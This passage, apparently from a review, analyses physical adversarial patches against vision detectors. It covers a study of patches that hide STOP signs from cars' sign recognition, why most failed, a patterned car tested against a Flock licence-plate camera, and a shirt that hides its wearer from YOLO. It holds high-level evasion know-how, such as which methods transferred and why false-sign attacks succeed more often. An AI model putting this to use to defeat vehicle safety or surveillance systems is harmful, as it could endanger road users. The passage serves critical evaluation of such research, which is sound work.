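Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, far below the average of 51.6% in the original papers. The published rates also did not predict which methods would work. FTE had by far the highest published rate but fooled no car, while RP2 had the lowest and produced one of the two successes.

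Both successes were with STOP signs, on the car that reads both kinds of sign. Without a patch, that car displayed the STOP sign in every run. Wang and colleagues tested no plain stickers, but four other STOP sign patches failed on the same car, so covering part of the sign was not enough. The two successful patches, each made on one model, therefore probably transferred to a commercial system. Success depended on the source model, because RP2 failed when the patch was made on YOLOv5 and SIB failed when it was made on Faster R-CNN. Wang and colleagues did not test a patch made on both models.

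### Why most of the patches failed on cars

Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the shortfall comes from how cars use a detector's output. They showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars retained the detection every time, an effect the researchers call spatial memorisation. A hiding patch therefore has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because the car can retain a single detection.

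In a simplified case, suppose a car has $n$ independent chances to detect a sign, and the patch hides the sign each time with probability $f$. The sign stays hidden throughout with probability $f^n$, which is about 8% for five chances and $f = 0.6$. An attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign needs to work only once, so it succeeds with probability $1-(1-f)^n$, or about 99% for the same numbers.

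Measurements with printed signs show the same pattern. On six unseen detectors, the three hiding attacks worked 39% of the time on average over distances of up to 30 metres. When Wang and colleagues required success throughout the approach, the average fell to 13%. SIB's false-sign attack reached 64% on the same detectors once they accounted for memorisation, compared with 12% for its hiding attack. They did not test false signs on the cars.

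Memorisation cannot explain all the failures, because the car that recognises only STOP signs did not use it, yet all six patches failed on that car. Its detector may have been too different from both source models. Wang and colleagues cannot explain why another car's STOP sign detection was so vulnerable. They speculate that its maker may have tuned the detector to avoid false alarms, or been slow to adopt newer models.

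Each result comes from three runs. A patch with a true success rate of 63% would fail all three about 5% of the time, so the true success rate may be moderate in some of the 28 failures. The low speed probably helped the cars too, since it gave their cameras more time to detect each sign. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested one model from each of four brands. They reported their findings to the manufacturers, who may have changed their systems since.

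### A patterned car

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, whose project noRecognition makes patterns intended to defeat surveillance software, presented a test in which he and the media company Donut Media covered a Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock Safety licence-plate camera. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We proved it was effective."

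A later account by Carscoops (2026) describes more limited success. The camera identified the unwrapped car as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car when the bodywork was wrapped, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too. According to Swearingen, it saves a picture only if its confidence is at least 75%.

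Windows help make a car recognisable, so covering them with plain film might also have lowered the camera's confidence. The team would have had to wrap the same surfaces in a plain colour to separate the two effects, but Carscoops mentions no such test. Swearingen does use this kind of control in his digital tests. Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) describes how he starts with pictures of people in plain clothes and replaces only the clothing with a pattern.

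Carscoops does not say how many times the fully wrapped car drove past the camera. If it did so only once, the result is weak evidence that the wrap works reliably, because a wrap that works one time in 20 would sometimes succeed on the first attempt.

It is also unclear whether the camera's detector was an unseen model. Swearingen's program tests a pattern on detectors and keeps adjusting it while they still find the object, so those detectors are source models. He told reporters his patterns had defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried. TechSpot says the 11 include software used in systems associated with Flock cameras. If the camera in the test ran the same software, the program had already used its detector to develop the pattern. If not, the test may show transfer from several source models to an unseen one.

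Defeating all 11 detectors may have taken more than one pattern. In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen calls beating a single model "a solved problem" and says he is still searching for one pattern that works across many. According to the article, a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several others. This is consistent with the claim that joint optimisation helps, but the article gives no figures for it.

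Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. This may keep the patterns effective when the models are updated, but it makes independent testing harder.

### A patterned shirt

The Berlin artist Simon Weckert made a shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. In 404 Media's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, a reporter describes trying it. A screen showed a box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he took it away, and disappeared again when he put it back.

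The repetition makes it unlikely that the detector stopped detecting him by coincidence. But a shirt held up in front of someone also covers much of the body, and the reporter does not mention trying an ordinary shirt, which might also have had some effect, as the plain patches did in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

Weckert (2026) says in *Digital Camouflage* that he developed and tested the pattern on YOLO. The demonstration therefore used a detector from the same family as the source model, and possibly the same version. At best, it shows transfer between versions of YOLO, which Yan and colleagues' pedestrian patches achieved with one source model.

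Weckert claims little more than this. He writes that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and he makes no claim about any government system. Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* makes the much stronger claim that AI video systems cannot detect the shirt. Nobody outside the Berlin police and their supplier can check that claim for the cameras that prompted the work, because the manufacturer's name is secret.

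### Separating joint optimisation from everything else

Only the trials on Clarifai and on the vision-language models compared different numbers of source models, and both used perturbations in digital files. A physical trial could fail for many reasons besides the number of source models. The single-model patches that failed on cars are not evidence that joint optimisation was necessary, because the same memorisation would have affected a joint patch.

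Two patches optimised on a single source model hid a STOP sign from a car, which is evidence against the claim that no patch transfers without joint optimisation. The result is not evidence about targeted transfer, because the car only had to miss the sign rather than identify it as a particular object.

To compare the patches directly, researchers would alternate a single-model patch, a jointly optimised one and a plain one on the same system, so that changes in the light affected all three equally. To distinguish a 50% success rate from a 20% one by the usual statistical standards, they would need about 39 runs for each optimised patch. Wang and colleagues took over two hours for 42 runs, so 78 would take nearly four hours for one car and one sign.

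Even then, the result would apply only to those two patches. Patches made by the same method vary, and repeating the test with the same two would not show how much. The researchers would need to print several patches of each kind and finish testing them before the manufacturer updated the system.
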